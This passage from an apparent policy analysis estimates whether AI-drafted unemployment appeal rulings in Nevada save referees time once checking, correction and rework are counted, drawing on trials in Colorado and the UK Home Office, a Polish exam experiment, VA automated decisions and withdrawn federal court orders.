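A referee who opens the draft on the afternoon of the hearing may remember enough to reread very little of the transcript. Rereading a whole five-hour transcript would take 189 minutes, a quarter of it 47 minutes, and a tenth 19 minutes. These shares are only illustrations, but they show that memory could affect checking time more than reading speed does.

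Memory also fades, usually fastest at first. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found this pattern in the 1880s by testing his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables. A hearing is much easier to remember than nonsense syllables, so his exact rates don't apply. But weeks later, a referee might remember that the supervisor seemed confident and forget what time he said he arrived. Several similar attendance cases in the same month could make the details harder to separate.

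Good notes slow this loss, especially if they include timestamps from the recording. But a referee writes down what seems important during the hearing, so if the significance of the supervisor's arrival time becomes clear only later, the notes may not mention it. Reading the draft before the notes may also make its version of events feel familiar, so the referee is less likely to notice a gap.

A referee should review the evidence before writing a ruling even without AI, so only some of the rereading is extra work. If the referee reviews the record and decides the case before opening the draft, the same reading helps with both deciding the case and checking the draft. The referee then only has to compare the draft with findings already made. Checking adds the most work for a referee who would otherwise have written the ruling from memory and notes, and who now has to trace statements they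 did not write.

### Why reading the draft alone is not enough

A referee with little time might read the draft and return to the record only where something seems wrong. This works if errors are visible in the text, but a Polish experiment suggests they can be hard to see.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. In the written part, candidates have two hours to turn a description of a case into a reasoned judgment. The models had the same time limit and a search system that supplied past rulings and legal commentary. The researchers submitted the models' judgments without corrections, and the official exam committee marked them.

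All three models scored below the pass mark of 50 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. Each scored zero for its use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The errors included citing an article of the procurement law that does not exist and citing real provisions that did not fit the argument. The judgment written by GPT-4.1 also included a legal problem that was not in the case.

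GPT-4.1's judgment nevertheless resembled professional work. At first, the AI-written judgments seemed legally valid to the committee members, who said GPT-4.1's "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model, GPT-4o, failed to detect the problems even when given the correct legal analysis for comparison. It gave all three judgments between 85 and 90 points, including 28 out of 30 for the legal provisions that the committee had given zero.

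The experiment used only one exam case, and the examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. The models received a short written description of the facts and had no testimony to sort through. The committee found the facts in the GPT-4.1 and Claude judgments generally accurate, though Claude had largely copied them from the description. The results are therefore good evidence that polished writing can hide legal errors, but they are little help in estimating how often a draft would misstate or omit testimony.

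Karp and colleagues also tested how well the models extract simple details, such as dates and fees, from 101 cases. GPT-4.1 was right about 98 percent of the time, but a ruling contains many such details. If a draft had 20 of them, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, about one draft in three would contain at least one error. The researchers also suggest that supervised AI can make preliminary analysis and drafting 30 to 40 percent more efficient, but they give no timings to support this.

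All three models date from 2025, and today's much stronger systems would probably score higher on the same exam. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), however, identifies more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations and finds that the hallucination rate has not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and the documented cases include judges' own orders.

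A stronger model can also create more checking work because it cites more. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that three models mentioned in their exam answers. Without examples or legal texts to work from, OpenAI's o3 made 681 such references, of which 35 percent were false. The older GPT-4o made 103, of which 12 percent were false. With examples and the relevant law, o3 made 552 references, of which 126, or 23 percent, were false. These models are old too, and a drafting tool that cites only from a fixed list of Nevada laws should do better.

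Some newer results favor AI. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a study in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers to legal questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI answers to those from their peers. This suggests that AI legal writing can be good in substance as well as style. However, the professors were judging answers to legal questions, and a referee could agree with every legal point in a draft without knowing that it left out the supervisor's admission.

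## When does a draft save time once checking, correction and rework are counted?

An AI draft saves no time on the simplest rulings and saves hours on the longest ones, according to Nevada's own figures. Whether it saves time on a ruling that takes about an hour to write depends on how much of the hearing record the referee has to reread.

### A simple model

The following formula is an original illustration and does not come from Nevada or from any published study.

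> Time saved = unaided writing time − (preparing inputs + checking + correcting + chance of a missed error × rework time)

| Term | Meaning | Invented figure for the hotel cook's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing time | Minutes the referee needs to research and write the ruling without AI, including any rereading of the record | 60 |
| Preparing inputs | Minutes staff spend uploading exhibits, fixing the transcript and instructing the tool | 3 |
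| Checking | Minutes the referee spends comparing the draft with the record and the law, and looking for omissions | 20 |
| Correcting | Minutes the referee spends changing what is wrong | 5 |
| Chance of a missed error | The added chance, compared with an unaided ruling, that an error gets past the referee and causes rework | 2% |
| Rework time | Minutes staff later spend on a correction, reopening, appeal or remand | 180 |

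About 2% of rulings need rework, which takes 180 minutes, so the formula adds an average of 3.6 minutes to every ruling. With that included, the draft in the cook's case takes 31.6 minutes in total and saves about 28 minutes.

Referees also make mistakes when they write alone, so the chance of a missed error is calculated as the chance in a checked AI draft minus the chance in an unaided ruling. If checked drafts contained fewer errors than unaided rulings, this figure would be negative and the saving would grow.

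Nevada's tool takes about five minutes to produce a draft. Those minutes count as working time only if the referee waits for the draft instead of working on another case. The wait would matter for a ruling that takes 10 minutes to write.

### Three rulings

According to Nevada's latest figures, reported in The Nevada Independent, a ruling takes 10 minutes to several hours unaided, and reviewing an AI draft takes 10 to 30 minutes. Stanfield told Route Fifty that a ruling with several witnesses could take up to a day. These figures give a short case and a long case, with a one-hour ruling in between.

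The first calculation counts only the agency's review time of 10 to 30 minutes and assumes that this includes correction. It sets preparation and rework at zero because Nevada has published no figures for them. These assumptions favor the AI draft.

The second calculation adds one full reading of the testimony at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. It keeps the agency's 10 to 30 minutes for the referee to compare the draft with the testimony. If the agency's figure already includes some rereading, the calculation counts that rereading twice and understates the saving. The five-hour hearing is the longest that Stanfield mentioned, and the two shorter hearings are assumptions.

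| Unaided writing time | Length of hearing | Result with 10 to 30 minutes of review | Time to reread the testimony | Result with a full reread plus review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 to 20 minutes lost | 13 minutes | 13 to 33 minutes lost |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 to 50 minutes saved | 38 minutes | From 8 minutes lost to 12 saved |
| 1 day (8 hours) | 5 hours | 450 to 470 minutes saved | 189 minutes | 261 to 281 minutes saved |

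Whether a draft saves time on a 10-minute ruling depends on which of the agency's estimates of review time is right. Stanfield's earlier estimate of three to five minutes would mean a saving of five to seven minutes, but under the later estimate the draft saves no time at best. A referee who can write a ruling in 10 minutes probably remembers the case well and has standard wording to hand, which leaves little work for the tool.

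For the day-long ruling, a draft saves time under every assumption in the table. Even a slow reader, at 175 words a minute, would finish the transcript and a 30-minute review in under five hours, saving more than three. If the day Stanfield described included one full reading of the transcript, 189 of the 450 to 470 minutes saved with the quick review would come from skipping that reading.

### The assumption that changes the answer

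For the one-hour ruling, a full reread can turn a time saving into a time loss, depending on what the referee would have done without AI.

If the referee would reread the transcript anyway, and the hour covers only the writing that follows, the unaided total is 98 minutes, compared with 48 to 68 minutes for the AI draft. The saving is 30 to 50 minutes, the same as with no rereading, because rereading adds the same time to both totals.

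Now suppose the referee would normally write from memory and notes, and rereads the transcript only to check the AI's draft against it. The unaided total is then 60 minutes, and most or all of the saving disappears. The same happens if the 60 minutes already include rereading, because the draft can then replace only the other 22 minutes of work. Nevada has not said what its unaided times include, so its figures don't show which of these cases fits a typical appeal.

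Correcting drafts can also change whether they save time. Nevada's contract allows the tool to reach the wrong decision in one draft out of 10. If the referee has to rewrite each of those rulings from scratch, and the agency's review time doesn't include that work, rewriting adds an average of a tenth of the unaided writing time to each ruling. That is six minutes for a one-hour ruling and 48 minutes for a day-long one. For a one-hour ruling with a full reread, the result would then range from a loss of 14 minutes to a saving of six.

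### The break-even point

The break-even point is the checking and correcting time at which an AI draft takes as long as writing unaided. It equals unaided writing time minus preparation time and average rework time. With the cook's figures, this is 60 − 3 − 3.6, or about 53 minutes. A referee who checks and corrects the draft in less than that saves time.

The same 6.6 minutes of preparation and rework would leave a break-even point of 3.4 minutes for a 10-minute ruling and 473 minutes for a day-long one, so small fixed amounts of time matter mainly in short cases.

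The break-even point can also be expressed as a hearing length. If a ruling takes an hour to write and reviewing a draft takes 10 to 30 minutes, the referee has 30 to 50 minutes left to reread testimony. At average reading speed, that is enough for 48 to 79 minutes of testimony. If the hearing is longer, using the draft would take longer than writing unaided, unless the referee would have reread the testimony anyway or the longer hearing also made the ruling slower to write.

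An office can use these differences to decide which cases to give the tool. Suppose that out of 100 appeals, 50 need a ruling that takes 10 minutes to write, 40 need one that takes an hour and 10 need one that takes a day, and that reviewing each draft takes 20 minutes.

| How the office uses AI drafts | Total time for 100 rulings | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 128 hours | None |
| For every ruling, with review only | 33 hours | 95 hours |
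| For every ruling, with a full reread | 101 hours | 27 hours |
| For all but the 10-minute rulings, with a full reread | 82 hours | 46 hours |

If adjudicators only review the drafts, the 10 longest rulings account for about four-fifths of the time saved. If they do a full reread, the office saves more time by using the tool on only half its cases than on all of them. An average over all appeals would hide both effects, and an office rule that every ruling must start from an AI draft would not account for them.

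### Why faster writing has a limited effect

A drafting tool speeds up only the writing in an appeal. The referee still has to hold the hearing, which lasts as long as the parties need to give evidence, and decide what happened.

Suppose an appeal takes 60 minutes to hear, 30 to decide and 60 to write up, for a total of 150 minutes. An AI draft replaces the 60 minutes of writing with 20 minutes of checking and correcting.

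| | Hearing | Deciding | Writing or checking | Total | Appeals in a 35-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 30 | 60 | 150 minutes | 14 |
| AI draft with checking | 60 | 30 | 20 | 110 minutes | 19 |
| Perfect draft that needs no checking | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 minutes | 23 |

The third step is three times as fast with the AI draft, but the whole appeal takes only 27 percent less time. Even a perfect draft could cut the total by at most 40 percent. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers that speed up only part of a calculation.

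Long cases follow the same pattern. A five-hour hearing and a day of writing add up to 13 hours. If a 30-minute review of an AI draft replaces the writing, time spent on the ruling falls by 94 percent, but total time on the appeal falls by 58 percent. If the adjudicator also does a full reread, total time on the appeal falls by about a third.

A draft that proposes an outcome might also shorten the time a referee spends deciding the case. If that happens because the referee spends less time weighing the evidence, the tool is doing part of the referee's job. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation said in its award entry that the tool would instead free referees to concentrate on interpreting the law, judging witnesses' credibility and reaching decisions. Referees who used the saved time that way might produce better rulings, but they would close fewer additional cases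 than the drafting figures suggest.

### The verification-value paradox

Some lawyers doubt that AI can save much time on work that has to be accurate. The best-known statement of this doubt is *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) by Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland. Yuvaraj argues that each gain in efficiency from AI is matched by a greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is "often negligible".

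Yuvaraj argues that lawyers have to verify whatever an AI model produces, because models reproduce patterns in text with no direct connection to the facts, and nobody can see exactly how they arrive at an answer. Lawyers also have strict duties of honesty and must not mislead a court. He does not think automated checks solve the problem, because the checking software may have the same two flaws. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds a reason for it: the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients, and the more important verification becomes.

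Yuvaraj defines net value much as the formula above defines time saved. In a passage quoted in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he weighs the efficiency gain against the cost of manually checking the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The main difference is that he also counts money, such as salaries. His paper is about how lawyers ought to behave and does not rest on timings of lawyers at work.

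Under the formula, the paradox holds when checking and correcting a draft take nearly as long as writing the ruling, but not when they take much less time. It holds in some of the three Nevada cases, but not all.

| Unaided writing time | Review as a share of writing time | Full reread plus review as a share of writing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100–300% | 230–430% |
| 1 hour | 17–50% | 80–113% |
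| 1 day | 2–6% | 41–46% |

The paradox fits the 10-minute ruling, and also the one-hour ruling if the referee has to reread everything. It does not fit the day-long ruling, because even a full check takes less than half as long as writing the ruling.

An AI draft can save time on a complex ruling even if it needs a long check, because a complex ruling also takes much longer to write than a simple one. An article in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) gives the usual account, that verification is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. That is probably right about the minutes spent checking, but the saving depends on the difference between checking time and writing time.

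The arithmetic partly supports Yuvaraj's point about importance. Suppose another 10 minutes of checking would cut the chance of a missed error from 4 percent to 2 percent. If an error causes three hours of rework, the extra check saves 3.6 minutes on average and is not worth doing to save staff time. If an error causes 20 hours of rework, the check saves 24 minutes on average and is worth doing. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking. But the extra checking won't necessarily take as much time as the draft saved, so whether it cancels the gain has to be measured for each kind of work.

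An LLRX article, republished from the legal news site Above the Law, gives an example that supports the paradox. An AI tool does legal research that would take a person 10 hours and returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could, according to the article, take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case, and the tool stops saving time at 24 minutes. The result depends on the checking time, which the article assumes. If a lawyer who knew the field needed only five minutes per case, checking would take about two hours and the tool would save nearly eight.

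#### Is checking really extra work?

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, rejects Yuvaraj's argument entirely. It argues that AI creates no new duty because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. It also argues that editing a reasonable first draft is faster than writing from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data to show otherwise. The article cites a study of firms that use AI tools but gives no timings either.

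How much work checking an AI draft adds depends on who writes the drafts now. A judge whose law clerk drafts the opinions already reviews someone else's text. If AI replaces the clerk's draft, the judge's checking is not new work, although it may take longer if the judge trusts the tool less than the clerk. For a Nevada referee who writes alone, most of the checking is added work.

A reader's comment replying to the Slaw article argues that lawyers seldom start from a blank page, and that invented cases take extra time to check because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. A genuine citation from a textbook rarely causes that problem. Nevada's referees should lose little time this way if the tool cites only state and federal laws that they can look up by number. Stanfield's claim that the tool finds unfamiliar law sooner than a referee could is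 also plausible, because confirming a section of a statute is usually quicker than finding it.

Omissions are a harder case. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, that a reviewer can find something missing from a draft only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. If that were always so, the paradox would hold almost by definition for any task in which omissions matter. But a referee can look for omissions by rereading the record, without writing the ruling again. Rereading can use up all the time saved on the one-hour ruling, but the day-long ruling keeps more than half of its saving.

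Williams also notes that the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. To have that basis, they would need to know how often the tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams finds that existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and do so in ways that make the results hard to compare. Estimating rework in the formula would also require the other two measures.

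### What is known about correcting errors

At a July 13, 2026, House hearing on technology at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Sterling Thomas said employees "have to spend a lot of time correcting the mistakes of AIs", which makes their jobs harder, according to U.S. Medicine, a trade publication on federal health care. Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He called for a pilot program to test whether a tool makes an adjudicator's job easier.

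Thomas was speaking about "a lot of these tools" in general, and he did not say that VA had measured the problem in its own claims offices. His written testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), focuses on detecting errors. It warns that users may struggle to find errors in generative AI output because even the designers may not fully understand how the AI produces it, and that this could complicate matters for both claims staff and veterans who appeal. His remarks are informed testimony that correcting errors can take a lot of time, but he did not estimate how much.

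### Errors that repeat in thousands of decisions

The best recent figures on missed errors come from a system that does not use generative AI. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 30, 2026) examined automated decisions on monthly benefits for survivors of veterans whose deaths were related to their service. The system scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies predefined rules. If a claim satisfies the rules, the system can grant it and send the letter without human involvement. Staff handle the claims it cannot grant.

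The inspectors reviewed a sample of 160 grants from the 12 months to August 2024 and used it to estimate results for about 8,100. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter. Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out the other documents the system may have used. At least 7,000 notices omitted the findings in the survivor's favor that the law requires them to include.

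Some of the deficiencies were minor, such as internal sheets that listed information in the wrong order, so "nearly all" exaggerates the harm. The payment errors were more serious but affected only nine of the 160 sampled decisions. They included grants for deaths with no proven link to military service, grants to unverified claimants and wrong start dates. The inspectors estimated that improper payments, counting both overpayments and underpayments, totaled at least $2.7 million. Their central estimate was $6.7 million, but it is very uncertain because the sample contained so few errors.

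The agency maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements, though its staff had agreed with many of the inspectors' individual findings. It planned to move to a new system in April 2026 and to finish changing the decisions and letters by the end of October.

Nobody checked each of these decisions before it went out, so the review can't be used to estimate how long a check takes, but it is more useful for understanding rework. An analyst at the agency reported in April 2020 that automated decisions were leaving out evidence. The agency closed the report the same month without changing the system, and the inspectors found similar errors in decisions from September and October 2025. The agency's quality checklist for automated claims focused mainly on whether the system had extracted the data correctly and whether the grant was right. It did not cover favorable findings or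 require a thorough look at the evidence cited.

A fault in a shared system can affect thousands of decisions before anyone acts on it, whereas a referee's bad habit affects only that referee's cases. Generative AI's output varies more than that of fixed rules, but it can also have systematic faults. In some test appeals, for example, Nevada's tool failed to use all the documents. Suppose an office found such a fault after issuing 2,000 rulings and had to recheck each one for 30 minutes. The rechecking would take 1,000 hours. If each ruling would have taken an hour without AI and the draft had taken 30 minutes to review, the recheck would cancel the whole saving.

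### Two withdrawn court orders

The orders that federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew in 2025 are a small-scale example of rework from generative AI. Neals issued his decision in a securities lawsuit on June 30, according to Fox News. Wingate issued his order in a civil rights case on July 20. The errors included false quotations, misquoted state law and references to people who were not in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

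In a letter to the Senate, Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile information from the public docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one reached the docket before that review. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and he too described the release of the draft as human error, as reported in The Star's *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

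Neither case shows that a full check would have taken too long. Wingate's usual review might well have caught the errors, because citation software should flag a misquoted law, and a comparison with the list of parties should reveal anyone named who is not a party. The two orders also came to public attention because they contained errors, so they cannot show how often AI drafts lead to rework.

Rework can extend beyond the ruling that caused it. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft opinion and a printed copy of each case it cites, according to *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (Saxena, 2025). Neals introduced several levels of review and a written AI policy. If a chambers issued 200 opinions a year and a second review took 20 minutes, the new rule would take about 67 hours annually, including time spent on opinions drafted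 without AI. The formula would have to include those hours as part of the time lost to the original error.

### Who bears the costs

The person who saves time is often not the one who pays for a mistake.

| Cost | Who bears it | Part of Nevada's 10 to 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing inputs | Clerical staff or the referee | Unclear |
| Checking | The referee | Yes, but Nevada has not said how thorough it is |
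| Correcting | The referee | Unclear |
| Reopening or appeal | Referees, the Board of Review and both parties | No |
| An error that nobody reports | The party who wrongly lost | No |

Parties also do some of the checking. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants did so before Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. Those litigants had lawyers who could recognize a false quotation, and the clients presumably paid for the hours. The cook in the hypothetical Nevada appeal would have to find the mistake herself, explain it in a further appeal and wait for the result without benefits.

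Survivors who claim VA benefits face a similar problem when letters omit favorable findings. A favorable finding binds later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error, but a survivor who never learns that VA accepted a fact may not know to rely on it in a later claim. Anyone VA underpays goes without the money until someone notices, and the letter may not include enough information to reveal the error. Taxpayers bear the cost of overpayments unless VA recovers them.

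Errors that nobody reports cause no rework, so they add nothing to an agency's working time. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 AI-drafted rulings wrongly deny benefits because of a missed error, and six of the claimants appeal. If each appeal takes staff four hours, the rework comes to 24 hours, or less than a minute and a half for each of the 1,000 rulings. The agency would still record a large time saving. If the other 24 claimants each lost $4,000 in benefits, their combined loss of $96,000 would not appear in the agency's figures.

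## What happened when adjudicators' time was measured?

In the trial closest to Nevada's situation, unemployment adjudicators in Colorado saved an average of four seconds when AI drafted questions for them to send to claimants and employers. British asylum officials reported saving 23 minutes a case when AI summarized interviews for them, but that figure excludes the time specialists had already spent vetting the summaries. Both tasks are smaller than checking a full AI-drafted ruling, which no known trial has timed.

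### Colorado's trial of AI-drafted questions

Adjudicators at Colorado's labor department decide claims before any appeal, like the employee who first denied the hotel cook's claim. If something in a claim is unclear, they send follow-up questions to the worker, the employer or both.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe a tool they designed with the department to draft these questions. They chose the task after watching adjudicators at work. Many adjudicators kept their own banks of standard questions, which they searched, copied and edited for each claim. The adjudicator picks from a list of suggested topics or types an instruction, and the tool drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

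Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 old claims from workers who had quit. Each handled 10 claims a week, using the tool every other week, and was randomly assigned to start with or without it. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Because each person worked both ways, a fast adjudicator could not make either method look better. The trial produced 788 drafts, and the software logged how long each one took.

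Average drafting time was four seconds shorter with the tool. The p-value was 0.8, so a difference at least this large would appear about 80 percent of the time if the tool had no effect. A rough calculation from that p-value puts the true effect somewhere between 40 seconds saved and 30 seconds lost per draft, so a small saving is possible but a large one is unlikely. Magesh and colleagues describe claims that took two to five minutes as already very fast, so the average draft probably took longer than that.

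The tool seemed to help a little with easy claims. Adjudicators finished slightly more drafts in under two minutes when they had it, though this could be chance (p = 0.1). They said it helped them confirm quickly that a simple claim needed little work. On complex claims, editing the draft to focus on the most important details took up the time the tool had saved.

Nevada's figures show the opposite pattern, with AI saving the most time on the longest rulings. Those figures assume that reviewing a draft takes at most 30 minutes, however complex the case. If correcting a draft takes longer as cases get harder, as it did in Colorado, the savings on day-long rulings would be smaller than in Nevada's figures. The savings might still be substantial, because a long ruling contains far more writing for AI to replace than a list of four or five questions.

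The adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it completely. They could have saved time by editing less, but when members of the department's quality team compared edited and unedited drafts without knowing which was which, they strongly preferred the edited ones.

The same team found no clear difference in quality between the questions adjudicators wrote with the tool and those they wrote alone. The tool lengthened the questionnaires from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. Workers and employers have to answer the extra questions, and the trial did not measure how long that took them.

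All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. One called it "a great timesaver", while another liked it but was not sure it saved much time. Asking only whether the tool was useful would not have revealed this disagreement.

The adjudicators may have valued the tool for other reasons. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed. With the tool, these two asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used AI. Two people are too few to establish a general effect, but the result suggests that a tool could make decisions more consistent without making them faster.

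### Why old work is a misleading baseline

The quality reviewers also compared drafts from the trial with the questionnaires that adjudicators had sent when the claims were first decided. The AI looked much better by that comparison.

| Comparison | Reviewers preferred the first | Reviewers preferred the second | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI draft and original questionnaire | 54% | 31% | 90 |
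| Trial draft written without AI and original questionnaire | 56% | 26% | 105 |
| Trial draft written with AI and trial draft written without it | No clear difference | No clear difference | 750 |

Adjudicators in the trial beat the original questionnaires by at least as much without AI as with it (second row), so the first row alone is not good evidence that AI improved an agency's work.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than the people who originally handled the claims. They also worked without a backlog and saw all the details of a claim on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Any of these would improve the work of both groups in the trial, so only a comparison between the groups can isolate what the AI contributed.

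These comparisons concerned quality, and the trial did not compare drafting times with historical ones. But the same problem can affect claims about time. Nevada compared how long referees took with its tool to estimates of how long they used to take. If the referees who tested the tool were unusually capable, or had no other cases waiting, they might have written rulings faster than usual even without AI.

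The adjudicators in the Colorado trial were drafting questions, so they had no findings to check and no hours of testimony to search for omissions. Using AI to draft a full ruling would save more writing but leave more text to verify, and the trial can't show which effect would be larger.

The AI was also weak by current standards. Claimants' data could not leave the department's secure systems, so the researchers adapted a small version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. A current model might write questions that need less editing, but adjudicators would still have to read them and decide whether they suited the claim.

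The department's managers helped choose the eight participants, who were relatively experienced. New staff might gain more from a list of suggested topics. The trial was planned for five weeks and ran only a few weeks longer, so it could not show whether adjudicators would learn to edit faster. The lack of a backlog could also matter. Adjudicators under pressure might accept more drafts unchanged, which would save time but probably make the questions worse.

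### The Home Office's 23 minutes

Before deciding an asylum claim, officials at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, often have to read an interview transcript that can exceed 50 pages. The ministry therefore tested an AI tool that produces a short summary of the transcript. The tool does not draft the decision, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

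The pilot ran in two offices for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without.

Decision-makers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average. The Home Office did not publish the average times, but these figures imply about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

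This is weaker evidence than Colorado's. Participants recorded their own times, and the Home Office warns that such reports can be inaccurate. It chose the offices because they were available, and does not report assigning people or cases to the two groups at random. If the summary group had shorter transcripts or faster readers, part of the 23 minutes would not be due to AI. Each person also logged only about three cases per phase, so some cases may have gone unrecorded.

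Still, the saving is plausible. In a survey after the first phase, 77 percent of respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly. But only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and some interviewees said they saved very little time because it did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Just 26 of the 60 decision-makers answered the survey, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to respond.

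It is also unclear how the decision-makers saved those 23 minutes. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A summary might help them read a transcript faster by reminding them what the case is about, but they might also have skipped parts of the transcript. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, but did not report how much of each transcript the decision-makers read.

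The ministry also tested a search tool that finds and summarizes its guidance on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. In the pilot, 50 decision-makers used the tool and 30 did not. Those who used it reported saving 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They were still supposed to open the full guidance document. This result supports the idea that AI can shorten legal and factual research, which is part of what Nevada's tool does. But these times also came from the participants' own logs, and searching for guidance is different from checking a finished draft.

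### What happens if the vetting counts?

Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw it. They removed 9 percent of the summaries because of errors or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The 23-minute saving does not include the time spent on this vetting, which the Home Office did not publish.

The missing vetting time could change the result. Suppose the tool produces 100 summaries. Specialists vet them all and remove nine, and decision-makers save 23 minutes on each of the other 91. The total saving is 2,093 minutes, or about 21 minutes per summary produced. If vetting takes more than about 21 minutes per summary, the staff as a whole lose time.

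The next table assumes that a transcript page has 250 words and that the specialist reads at Brysbaert's average speed of 238 words a minute.

| Vetting time per summary | What the specialist could do in that time | Overall result per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Read the summary and check a few facts | 16 minutes saved |
| 21 minutes | Read a 20-page transcript once | No time saved or lost |
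| 53 minutes | Read a 50-page transcript once | 32 minutes lost |

Decision-makers without a summary spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript. A specialist who read the whole transcript to look for omissions would therefore probably have needed more than 21 minutes, and the pilot would then have used more staff time than it saved. If the specialists only spot-checked the summaries, the pilot probably saved time, but some errors and omissions may have reached the decision-makers.

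An agency might need to check every summary only during a pilot. It could then fix the problems and check only a sample. The time saved would then depend on how often the tool made mistakes in regular use and how long decision-makers took to find them.

### The British tool in regular use

The Home Office gave the summary tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's October 2026 report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it based the report on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and official responses to information requests. It says the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

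Specialists no longer vet every summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that they failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked after the rollout, or 22 percent. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced in that period, so Illingworth estimates that specialists checked about three in every 1,000, assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the ministry handles a month.

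The 22 percent is higher than the 9 percent that specialists removed in the pilot, but the two rates may not measure the same thing. Since the rollout, a summary has failed if specialists find it unhelpful for learning the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot make it fail. A summary with a serious omission could therefore pass, so the failure rate might have been higher under the pilot's standard. It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203 summaries.

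In the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries they found before they could waste anyone's time, but caseworkers now have to notice the faults themselves. If 22 percent of summaries saved no time and the rest saved 23 minutes each, the average saving would fall to about 18 minutes. It would fall further if caseworkers spent time finding the faults. Caseworkers reported only seven bad summaries to the ministry's dedicated inbox in four months, which suggests they rarely notice faults or rarely report them.

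No newer timings are public. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees access to official records, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the pilots' evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry has since told WIRED that it will publish updated evaluations of the rollout, and the inspector who monitors Britain's immigration system is considering an investigation.

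### A judge tests AI on his own case

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge who estimated that AI saves his clerks up to an hour on a chronology, also published a more detailed test in *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025). His staff uploaded the record of a trial about a Texas election law to Merlin, a document search tool that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts.

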